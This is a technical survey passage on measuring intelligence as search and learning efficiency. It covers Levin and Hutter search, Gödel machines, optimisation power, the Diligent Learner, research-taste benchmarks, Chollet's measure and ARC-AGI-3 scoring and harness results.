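This factor is the same for small and large problems, so Levin search counts as asymptotically optimal. But a 20-bit program is shorter than three typed characters. With a 40-bit program, the one second becomes 35,000 years, and with a 100-character program (800 bits), the factor is almost 10²⁴¹. Faster hardware helps very little. Schmidhuber (2007) estimated that computers had been getting roughly 1,000 times faster per euro each decade. At that rate, Levin search on a fixed budget gains 10 bits a decade, and it would take 780 years to get from 20-bit programs to 800-bit ones.

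A cruder method gives the first program on a list every second step, the next program every second remaining step, and so on, so that program number *k* takes about 2^k times as long as it would alone. A textbook by Li and Vitányi suggested that this method is asymptotically worse than the phased search. Hutter replied that it is slower by at most a constant factor, because the phased search is itself a program on the list. He admits that this factor is rather large.

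### Searching for proofs of speed

Hutter's own algorithm removes the multiplicative factor of 2^l(p), and its answers do not have to be quick to check. It starts with a formal specification of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it, and runs three processes at once:

- Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. Whenever one proves that some program *p* always gives the specified answer within a time bound *t*, process A puts *p* and *t* on a list.
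- Process B gets another 10%. It calculates the listed bounds for the input in question and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
- Process C gets the remaining 80%. It runs that program for 1 step, then starts again and runs it for 2, 4, 8 and so on, switching whenever process B finds a lower bound, until a run finishes.

For every program *p* with a provable time bound *t*, and every input *x*, Hutter proves that:

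total time ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c

d = 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t))

c = 40 × 2^(l(proof) + 1) × O(l(proof)²)

O(…) means at most a fixed multiple of the expression in brackets, and *l* is again a length in bits. The factor of 5 comes from process C. Its runs double in length, so by the time one is long enough, they add up to at most four times the bound. Process C gets only 80% of the computing time, which raises the factor to 4/0.8 = 5. Giving it a larger share brings the factor close to 4, which was the best Hutter could do in 2002. Schmidhuber's later survey gives the factor as 1 + ε, for any ε above zero.

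The large factor *d* multiplies only the time it takes to calculate a bound. For a bound like 2n³, this time is very short, so the term matters less as problems grow. The constant *c* is a much greater obstacle. If the shortest proof is 1,000 bits long, or about 125 typed characters, *c* is more than 10³⁰² steps. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10³⁶.

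The guarantee also covers only programs whose correctness and speed someone could prove. Hutter needed this restriction because of Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have an endless series of faster and longer programs, and therefore no fastest one.

### Gödel machines

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, tried to reduce the constants. A Gödel machine starts with a proof searcher and an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning program. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and its utility function. The utility is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, taking account of the resources that computation uses. The searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine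 switches as soon as the searcher finds such a proof. The new code can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

The value of keeping the current software includes the value of searching further and perhaps switching to something better later. Suppose that the machine has a million steps left and earns 1 point per step. Rewrite A would raise this to 1.1 but delete the proof searcher. If left alone, the searcher will find rewrite B after 10,000 steps, and B earns 1.5 points per step. Waiting for B is worth 1,495,000 points and switching to A only 1,100,000, so no sound proof can favour A. If A kept the searcher and did not slow it down, switching to A and later to B would be worth 1,496,000 points, and a proof could favour A. Schmidhuber calls every rewrite globally optimal in the sense that it must be proved better than continuing to search for later rewrites.

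This guarantee contains no factor such as 5 or 2²⁰, but the machine still has to find its first proof. The initial searcher applies a form of Levin search to programs that print proofs. If a 100-bit program can print a 1,000-bit proof, finding the proof this way takes about 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as running that program, whereas searching proofs in order of length would require checking about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. If the machine can prove that the change is worthwhile, it can later replace this searcher with a faster one, so in principle it can reduce even the slowdowns that O() notation ignores.

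By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent axioms strong enough for arithmetic leave some true statements unprovable, so the Gödel machine may have to ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber acknowledges that in some environments it can never prove that any rewrite is useful, and so keeps its initial problem solver forever, however bad that is. His optimality theorem therefore guarantees the quality of each rewrite but not a minimum level of performance.

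*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* replies that if no provably useful rewrite exists, "humans will not find one either". This is true of provable improvements, but engineers often adopt a change because it did well in tests. A Gödel machine can use test results too, since its proofs concern expected utility, but someone must write axioms that specify how those results bear on future reward.

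### What an optimal exponent conceals

Hutter illustrated the algorithm with matrix multiplication, on which there has since been much progress. Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices by computing each entry of the product directly takes n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen divided each matrix into four blocks and showed how to multiply the matrices with seven block products instead of eight. Repeating this within the blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81 operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of *n* that any method can get arbitrarily close to.

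According to *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026), decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent to 2.371177. OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 in October 2026. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) re-proved this bound and showed that the same ingredients could not give a lower one, which left open whether a different method could. In November, OpenAI released a proof that no method can, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected it to be 2 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

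For matrices with a million rows, the powers of *n* are:

| Exponent | Operations for n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants |
|---|---|
| 3 (entry by entry) | 10¹⁸ |
| 2.81 (Strassen) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2.371177 (best before OpenAI's results) | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| 9/4 (optimal) | 3.2 × 10¹³ |

The optimal exponent reduces the count by a factor of 5.3 compared with the earlier bound, but the new method is slower at this size if its constant is more than 5.3 times as large. A method that takes a million times n^(9/4) operations is faster than the entry-by-entry method only when n exceeds 100 million, and a matrix of that size has 10¹⁶ entries.

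The actual constants appear to be far worse. Pass gives a different algorithm for each exponent above 9/4. Each one, like Strassen's, applies a fixed rule for multiplying matrices of *v* by *v* blocks, and *v* grows as the exponent approaches 9/4. By Pass's inequalities, even an exponent just below 2.371177 requires *v* to exceed 10⁸⁰⁰⁰. The algorithm pads smaller matrices with zeros to that size, so it is useless for a matrix with a million rows. Pass calls this algorithm "galactic", and Maier expects no change in practical computing. Another construction might need a much smaller *v*.

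The November proof also shows that, for every number of rows n, at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions are needed, not counting additions. For a million rows this is 1.6 × 10¹³, so the fastest possible program could use up to about 63,000 times fewer multiplications than the entry-by-entry method. The exponent doesn't determine how much of that saving is possible.

Hutter's 2002 algorithm already had the optimal exponent for matrix multiplication. If its axioms are strong enough, it will eventually find proofs for algorithms like Pass's, so for any exponent above 9/4, its running time is at most a constant times *n* raised to that exponent. Anyone could have written it down then and correctly claimed to have an algorithm with the best possible exponent, without knowing that exponent or a faster way to multiply matrices. Hutter wondered at the time whether a method with about *n*²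 log *n* steps existed, and the 2026 proof shows that it doesn't.

### Whether an optimal searcher is superintelligent

Schmidhuber's 2007 survey defines intelligence in terms of what universal optimal problem solvers can do. This has some appeal because such solvers have broader abilities than any person. For example, no human method with a provable time bound can be more than about 5 times faster than Hutter's algorithm on large enough instances of any formally specified problem.

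The verbal definitions of superintelligence, however, compare machines with people at tasks that people face. On those tasks, Hutter's algorithm would still be checking proofs long after the people had finished. Its guarantee would also hold, with a larger *c*, for a program that did nothing for 10¹⁰⁰ steps and then ran the algorithm, so having this guarantee can't be what people mean by intelligence. The algorithm also needs a formal specification, and Hutter says that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. Much of the social skill and general wisdom in Bostrom's 1998 definition involves such problems. Schmidhuber also writes in his survey that the algorithm is not quite the "holy grail" of computer science, because the additive constant may be huge.

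Gödel machines in general do not merit the label "superintelligent" either, since one may keep a poor problem solver forever. One that rewrote itself into a program that far surpassed people within the time available would be superintelligent because of that performance, not because it satisfied Schmidhuber's theorem. Learning agents whose optimality gap shrinks to zero only in the limit would likewise qualify only through their performance in the time available.

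An asymptotic guarantee does not measure how well a searcher chooses what to try first. If a new programming language shortens a useful program from 40 bits to 20, Levin search can find it about a million times sooner, but its optimality guarantee is the same in both languages. Experts outperform novices largely because they choose better what to try first. A language model whose proposed steps are often right outperforms blind search largely for the same reason.

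## Measuring how much search an agent saves

One way to measure how well an agent chooses what to try is to ask how much longer a worse searcher would take to do as well. The worse searcher may be random search, a less intelligent agent or a human expert, and the choice strongly affects the measurement.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) uses blind chance as the baseline and counts in bits. One orders all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and finds the share that are at least as good as the outcome the agent reached. The optimisation power is then:

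OP = −log₂(number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached / number of possible outcomes)

An outcome in the top 1/1,024 of possible outcomes is worth 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. Random picking would take 1,024 attempts on average to do as well, and each further bit doubles that number. A single success could still be luck, so only repeated success is good evidence of ability.

The formula uses the order of the outcomes but not how much better one is than another. Yudkowsky explains in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that utilities have no natural scale. Multiplying them all by 5 or adding 3 to each changes none of an agent's choices, so comparing the average utilities of two agents with different goals is meaningless. Their scores in bits can be compared, because each depends on how rare an outcome that good is by the agent's own standards.

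An observer still has to work out what the agent prefers. If the observer assumes that a lottery "wanted" exactly the numbers that came up, every draw gets the maximum score. Yudkowsky responds by giving complicated preferences a low prior probability, much as the universal prior does with complicated environments.

### Dividing by resources

Exhaustive search always finds the best outcome if it has time to finish, so optimisation power alone would rank it above any human. Yudkowsky therefore described intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" and suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Without that division, natural selection might look as intelligent as human engineers, although it had 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments. With the same resources, engineers would have produced far better designs than biology.

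The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing bits by resources makes little sense. If one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, their ratios are equal, but random search would need about 10¹² attempts to match the first and 10²⁴ to match the second. The second mind has saved about a trillion times as many attempts with only twice the computation. Yudkowsky agreed that the second mind was probably better designed.

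Hanson preferred a production function, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of its inputs and features. It can be used to calculate how much the output rises with a little more of each input. Yudkowsky replied that this still divides output by resources, only in smaller amounts, and that many of a mind's inputs and outputs have no common unit. For example, it is unclear how to measure the resources someone uses when they draw on a thousand memories to write an essay. Market prices would supply a unit, but they reflect the judgement of the economy that sets them, so they can't be used to measure that economy's intelligence.

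Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving", and that only a partial ordering might be possible. An agent that does better than another with the same resources ranks higher, but if it does better with more resources, there may be no way to rank the two.

### Counting outcomes, and easy problems

The formula works only if outcomes can be counted. When they vary continuously, one needs a measure, a rule that assigns a weight to each range of outcomes. Suppose a machine tries to cut the smallest square plate it can, with sides of up to 10 cm, and manages 1 cm. If all side lengths are equally likely, the result is in the best tenth and worth 3.3 bits. If all areas are equally likely, it is in the best hundredth and worth 6.6 bits. The choice of measure is as arbitrary as the choice of reference machine in universal intelligence.

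A perfect result can also have an infinite score. In an example from the discussion of *Draft Introduction to Optimization*, outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, weighted equally, and lower is better. Any number above 0 gets a finite score, but exactly 0 gets infinitely many bits. The defense given there is that hitting exactly 0 would be infinitely surprising. With real measurements, though, the score would depend on the precision of the measurement.

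Another objection is that some problems have very few solutions but are easy to solve. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay about economic definitions compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. The only solutions are all 0s and all 1s, so solving it is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the output must be a pleasant song as an MP3 file. Far more outputs qualify, so the song is worth fewer bits, even though writing a good song is harder than writing the few lines of code that solve the first task.

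Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately think of a short program for it. He said someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether each was right would find it harder than the song. The commenter answered that this changes the problem, and that if the tester instead reported how close each string was, fixing the bits would still be much easier than composing a song.

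A similar problem with checkers comes up in the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*. A program can now play provably correct checkers from the standard starting position without searching, which seems to imply that playing checkers requires no optimisation power. The suggested solution is to treat "impressiveness" as a separate and more complex notion.

These replies keep optimisation power as a measure of how unlikely a result would be by chance, but they give up the idea that more bits always mean more intelligence. Yudkowsky suggested also asking how hard it is to find an algorithm that solves the problem, which would give the credit for checkers to the programmers. But this requires a baseline for searching among programs, and that baseline depends on the programming language, as it does in Levin search.

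### The Diligent Learner

*From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2025) analyses the search made by a language model that reasons in steps, whereas optimisation power scores a finished result. Their example is to prove that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c*, no two of which share a factor, satisfy a² + b² = 6c². One might first compare the sizes of the two sides, get stuck, and start again. Looking at remainders after division by 2 also fails, because both sides can be even. Division by 3 works because a square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, and *a* and *b* are not both multiples of 3. The left side therefore leaves 1 or 2, while the right side leaves 0.

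Textbook solutions usually show only the steps that worked. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a Diligent Learner, which trains on such solutions, starting with their last steps, and learns from its own failed attempts how to recover. It searches depth-first, extending one line of reasoning until it proposes a solution or decides to backtrack and names the earlier step to return to. They assume a validator that can tell whether a complete chain of reasoning is valid. Checking a chain is usually much easier than finding a valid one.

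A partial chain counts as correct if some continuation of it leads to a valid solution within a maximum length, Tmax. The step-success probability γ (which is not the discount factor here) is the chance that the model's next step keeps a correct chain correct. The theorem has two assumptions:

- For some fixed γ above zero, an efficient learning algorithm can produce a model whose next step is correct with probability at least γ, at every position in the chain.
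- An efficient learning algorithm can learn to recognise a sufficiently long incorrect chain and return to the last point at which it was still correct.

"Efficient" means that the number of examples and the running time grow at most polynomially with the length of the text and the accuracy required. The assumptions allow rare exceptions, on a share ε of cases. If the learner makes at most B attempts at each step, it finds a correct solution with probability at least 1 − 4δ, where:

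B = log(Tmax/δ)/γ, rounded up

ε = γδ/(2Tmax)

number of backtracks ≤ (B − 1) × (Tmax − 1)

Here log is the natural logarithm and δ is a small number the designer chooses. With γ at 0.1, Tmax at 100 and δ at 0.01, the learner needs at most 93 attempts per step and 9,108 backtracks to have at least a 96% chance of success. If it could not backtrack, and each step had exactly a 0.1 chance of being right, it would complete a 50-step solution on average once in 10⁵⁰ attempts.

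The search stays feasible because a correct step takes about 1/γ attempts on average, and backtracking preserves the steps that were already right. The attempts needed for each step therefore add up instead of multiplying. If γ halved with every step, the number of attempts per step would double each time and the search would soon become impractical. In terms of optimisation power, a γ of 0.1 leaves at most 3.3 bits of search at each step, however long the solution is.

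Knowing how far to backtrack is just as important. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua construct a route-finding problem that starts with a fork where the right choice is very hard to predict. The rest of the route is easy to follow, and reaching the end shows whether the choice was right. With 20 such routes in a row, a model that guesses at each fork and never goes back succeeds about once in a million attempts, while one that returns to the latest fork after each failure needs about 40 guesses.

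The assumptions are more demanding than they look. With the numbers above, ε is 5 in a million, so the learner must almost always return to exactly the right step. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua show that it can return too late fairly often, but must rarely return too early, because that discards correct work. They call the assumptions mild and realistic, but acknowledge that nobody has yet tested them on natural problems. The need for a validator also limits where the result applies, since proofs and programs are much easier to check than business plans.

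### Testing whether γ holds up

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) measured γ on a puzzle with controllable depth. A hidden rule turns a row of 0s and 1s into one output bit. The rule consists of many terms, each with its own on-off switch and set of three data bits out of 12. A term equals 1 if its switch is on and all three of its bits are 1. The output is 1 if an odd number of terms equal 1.

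At depth *g*, the model is given the first *g* terms and has to find the next one. It also gets 32 rows with their outputs. In these rows the next term is on, all later terms are off, and the known terms are on or off at random. The model must work out what the known terms contribute to each output and remove it. The rows where a 1 remains all have 1s in the three bits the model has to find. There are 220 possible sets of three bits, so a random guess is right 0.45% of the time.

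Koplow and colleagues chose the terms independently, so the known terms alone provide no information about the next one. At large depths, the rows alone provide very little, because the known terms scramble the outputs. Greater depth requires more calculation but not more rows.

They first tested four Qwen3 models, with 4 or 30 billion parameters. Without tools, even the best of these was close to chance by depth 31. They then tested two frontier models, with and without the ability to write and run code:

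| Depth | Sol 5.6, no tools | Sol 5.6, tools | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Server errors ended four of Sol's attempts with tools at depth 255. Counting these as failures lowers its score there to 88%.

Running the code mattered more than seeing it. In another experiment, two of the Qwen3 models used tools to solve a step at depth 31, then had to solve the next step without running code. The successful program was still in their context, but they scored at most 0.4%, and three chances to revise their answers did not help.

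The results show that γ can drop sharply when a language model works alone, and that γ is a property of the whole system, including its tools. They are weaker evidence of how well a model chooses a promising line of reasoning, because a fixed calculation determines the right step in this task. Koplow and colleagues also supplied the correct earlier terms at every depth, so the models never had to backtrack.

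Falling to chance is also less damaging in this puzzle than elsewhere. Random guessing keeps γ at 1/220 at any depth. With the same Tmax and δ as before, the Diligent Learner would then need up to about 200,000 backtracks, which a computer could manage if backtracking stayed reliable. An open-ended proof has far more possible next steps, so random guessing would give a much lower γ.

### Choosing which hypothesis to test

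In science, experiments often take the place of the validator, and each one takes time. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defines intelligence as efficiency in choosing hypotheses. Two systems get the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, and each produces a ranked list of hypotheses. The more intelligent system's hypotheses pass experimental tests more often on average, with each hypothesis weighted at least as heavily as those ranked below it. Holding knowledge equal keeps a system from looking more intelligent merely because it knows more.

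Luuk's simulations reduce this to one number, β, between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the hypothesis that would bring the greatest immediate gain, as if it had consulted an oracle. Otherwise it picks at random. If a share *r* of the available hypotheses is productive, the chance of picking a productive one is:

π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

The speed-up from higher intelligence is the ratio of these chances for two agents. Take agents with β at 0.9 and 0.1, and let a tenth of the hypotheses be productive. Their chances are 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, so the more intelligent agent is about 4.8 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how rare productive hypotheses are:

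| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Speed-up, 0.9 against 0.1 |
|---|---|
| All | 1 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 8.3 |
| Approaching none | Approaches 9 |

The ceiling of 9 is 0.9/0.1, and Luuk concludes that task difficulty cannot raise it. But this limit follows from how the model represents a less intelligent agent. An agent with β at 0.1 consults the oracle a tenth of the time, so it needs at most ten tests on average, even if only one hypothesis in a billion is productive. An agent that always picked at random would need a billion tests on average.

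A different model of the same contest gives a different ceiling. Suppose one hypothesis in a million is productive and neither agent ever rejects a productive one. The weaker agent rules out 90% of the bad hypotheses, and the stronger rules out 99.99%. If both then pick at random from what is left, the weaker agent needs about 100,000 tests on average and the stronger about 101, a speed-up of 990.

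Other assumptions also lower the speed-up. A given test takes every agent the same amount of time, so a more intelligent agent can't save time by designing a faster or more informative experiment. The oracle chooses tests only for their immediate gain, so no agent can do better by choosing a test for what it makes possible later. However, Luuk points out that the oracle is unrealistically strong because it knows the results of experiments that nobody has run.

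Luuk ran 100 simulations of each of six scenarios, in which some hypotheses became testable only after others had succeeded. The speed-up at 0.9 compared with 0.1 ranged from 1.8 to 8.9. These results agree with the formula, but they are not independent evidence for the ceiling because the simulated agents follow the same selection rule. Luuk also says the simulations are not an empirical model of deployed AI systems.

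A more robust point is that a large speed-up need not mean fast progress. When Luuk added three useless hypotheses for every real one, the speed-up rose from 1.8 to 7.5, mainly because the less intelligent agent wasted more time. The more intelligent agent slowed slightly, from 12 steps to 13. When each test took 100 times as long, even the oracle needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the corresponding scenario with quick tests.

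### Comparing the choice of experiments with human experts

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much better one agent chooses than another, which is an assumption in Luuk's formula. They tested "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments. *TastyBench* describes this ability as a multiplier on computing efficiency, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same amount of computation.

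Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two roles to separate taste from programming skill. The Researcher, either a person or the model under test, describes experiments in general terms and interprets the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiments and reports back, without knowing whether the Researcher is human. The eight tasks represent work in frontier AI research. On each task, a human expert must be able to do far better than a naive solution within 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI.

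Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, meaning it needed about 43% as much for the same result. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, similarly compares AI systems with people by the number of actions they take.

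This is direct evidence of superhuman efficiency in a kind of search that people regard as skilled work, and human performance is a more informative baseline than random choice. But the figure leaves out the computation that the Researcher uses to think, so it does not show whether the Researcher uses fewer resources overall than people do. It also covers only experiments that take hours and produce a score. In fields where each experiment takes months, running fewer experiments would save far more time, but the tasks do not test whether the models' advantage extends to those fields.

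The advantage also does not extend to every kind of research judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and scored them by how often they agreed with experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would give 50%. Because the test uses expert opinion as its standard rather than the result of an experiment, a model that judged proposals better than the experts did could also lose points.

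## Efficiency in learning new skills

An agent may need little search because it learns well, or because someone else did the searching beforehand. A chess program with a library of opening moves can play them well immediately because human players already worked them out. The AI researcher François Chollet based a definition of intelligence on this distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because a developer can produce it with built-in knowledge or with data. Given enough recorded games, a program that finds the most similar past position and copies the winning move could play chess well, but it couldn't adapt if one rule changed. Someone who sees only the final skill can't tell this program from a player who worked out the game in ten matches.

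Universal intelligence does not separate skill from the ability to learn either, since a precomputed lookup table of AIXI's first moves scores almost the maximum. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

### The formula

Chollet separates the learner from the skill it acquires. In a training phase, the learner works through a curriculum, which is a series of situations, its own responses and the feedback on them. The learner then produces a skill program, which responds to new situations in the evaluation phase without further help from the learner.

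The definitions use a conditional form of Kolmogorov complexity. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *y*. Let S be the shortest skill program that reaches a chosen level of skill, θ, on a task. Let R be the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training curriculum, and let A be the learner's state before training. Then:

Generalisation difficulty: GD = K(S | R, A) / K(S)

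Priors: P = (K(S) − K(S | A)) / K(S)

Experience: E = the sum, over every training step *t*, of (K(S | A_t) − K(S | A_t, d_t)) / K(S)

Here A_t is the learner's state at step *t*, and d_t is the data it receives at that step. Priors are the share of the solution that the learner has at the start. Experience is the relevant information in the training data, counting at each step only what the learner does not yet have.

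Generalisation difficulty (GD) is high when a program could pass every exercise and still fail the evaluation. If the exercises cover everything the evaluation tests, R is the solution and GD is zero. Chollet describes GD in prose as the share of the solution that R explains, but his formula gives the share that R leaves unexplained, and his argument depends on the latter.

The intelligence of a learner over a scope, meaning a chosen set of tasks, is:

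I = the average, over tasks T in the scope, of ω × θ × [the sum, over curricula C, of p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

The weight ω is the value someone places on the task, and p(C) is the probability of the curriculum. The sum includes only the curricula after which the learner reaches skill level θ, so a learner that succeeds with few curricula scores less than one that succeeds with many. In a second version of the formula, the best skill the learner can reach replaces θ. Chollet makes the scope of tasks explicit because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learner is efficient at every conceivable task.

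### A beginner and a veteran

Suppose there is one task and one curriculum, ω and θ are both 1, and the shortest solution is 100 bits long. A beginner starts with 20 of those bits and a veteran with 90. Both learn the task perfectly.

| | Beginner | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Priors, P | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Experience, E | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Bits still missing, given A and R | 40 | 5 |
| Generalisation difficulty, GD | 0.4 | 0.05 |
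| GD / (P + E) | 0.4 | 0.05 |

A test of skill would rank the two equal, but the beginner scores eight times as high on Chollet's formula. If the beginner absorbed only half of each lesson and had to hear everything twice, experience would rise to 1.6 and the score would fall to 0.4/1.8, or 0.22.

Priors and experience (P + E) add up to 1 for both learners in the table. This is the minimum, apart from small constants, for a deterministic learner that ends up with the shortest solution, because every bit of that solution came from the learner's starting state or its training. The sum exceeds 1 only when the learner wastes information. The veteran's built-in knowledge lowers its score by reducing how much the task requires it to generalize, and doesn't increase the denominator.

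Under this formula, a machine that already knew how to do every task in the scope would have a generalisation difficulty of zero on each one, and so an intelligence of zero, even if it outperformed every human and met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. This position seems fairer, because people call a quick student intelligent, but they also use the word for a judge who has not needed to learn a new skill for years.

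### What nobody can compute

Only θ is easy to measure, since a tester can run the skill program and score it. GD, P and E all depend on K, which is incomputable, and on S and R, which are shortest programs that no general method can find. Compression gives an upper bound on K, but P (priors) and E (experience) are each a difference between two such quantities. Subtracting one upper bound from another does not bound the difference. The program lengths also depend on the reference machine, as they do in universal intelligence.

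Priors are also hard to measure. The formula requires a complete description of the learner's starting state, which nobody has for a person. A language model's starting state is recorded in its weights, but nobody knows how much of a given solution they already contain. Chollet considers it generally impractical to quantify priors fully. Tests can instead hold priors roughly constant by using tasks that require only what every test-taker can be expected to know.

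Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, on this plan. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other and apply it to a new grid. The tasks assume only "core knowledge", which psychologists regard as innate or learned very early, such as the idea that objects persist. Chollet acknowledged from the start that the corpus did not quantify generalisation difficulty, that nobody had established its validity as a test, and that its tasks might be too few and too similar.

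The best program in the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, systems that continued training during the test reached 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with tasks that take people about 300 seconds instead of 30. That year's winning entry scored 24%. Scores on both tests are now close to the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results*, the score table of the foundation that runs the tests, lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

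### How ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent

A grid puzzle provides the examples, so it can't test how efficiently an agent gathers experience. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are for testing commercial models and 55 are for the annual competition. Each game has several levels and shows a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player has a few keys and in some games can also select a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts.

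The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the scoring rule. For each level:

level score = (the smaller of 1.15 and h/a)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the human baseline, the number taken by a roughly median player among those who completed the level on their first encounter with the game. An agent that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline therefore earns (1/10)², or 1%. In a linear scheme it would earn 10%, and an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would earn half marks. The foundation squared the ratio to separate near-human play from clumsy play. (The cap of 1.15 becomes 1.32 when squared, although the foundation also describes 115% as the highest level score.)

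Later levels count for more, because the first is a tutorial that even random play sometimes completes. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which total 15. Suppose an agent completes three levels, using as many actions as the baseline on the first, twice as many on the second and four times as many on the third. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and its score for the game is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1875)/15, or about 11%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by using very few actions on the easy ones. The overall score is the average over all games.

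To save money, the foundation stops a commercial model on any level once it has used five times the baseline number of actions. A model that would have needed ten times the baseline therefore scores zero on that level instead of 1%.

### From below 1% to 100%

At the benchmark's release, the four frontier models that the foundation tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better that spring, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation reviewed 160 recordings of their play to find out why. The models usually noticed what an action did but failed to work out a general rule from it. They also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions as a result.

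Models sometimes passed a level without working out its rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while relying on the false theory that a click teleported its character. The first level could be passed despite this error, but the second required the real mechanic. The model kept its false theory and never recovered.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) announced that Opus 5 had set a new record of 30.2%. By then there was a dispute about the harness, the software that passes the game to the model, returns its actions and controls what the model remembers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports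 that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first on the official leaderboard.

ARC Prize replied that its standard settings keep the comparison between companies fair, but it began publishing results for both setups. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The table compares results under the two setups. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

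| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize also lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2 and 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon without naming the setup. The Fable 5.2 figure presumably comes from an adapter, because it is far above the model's Standard score. As of early December 2026, Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra has a perfect score with the adapter.

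TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. In a like-for-like comparison, the score still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

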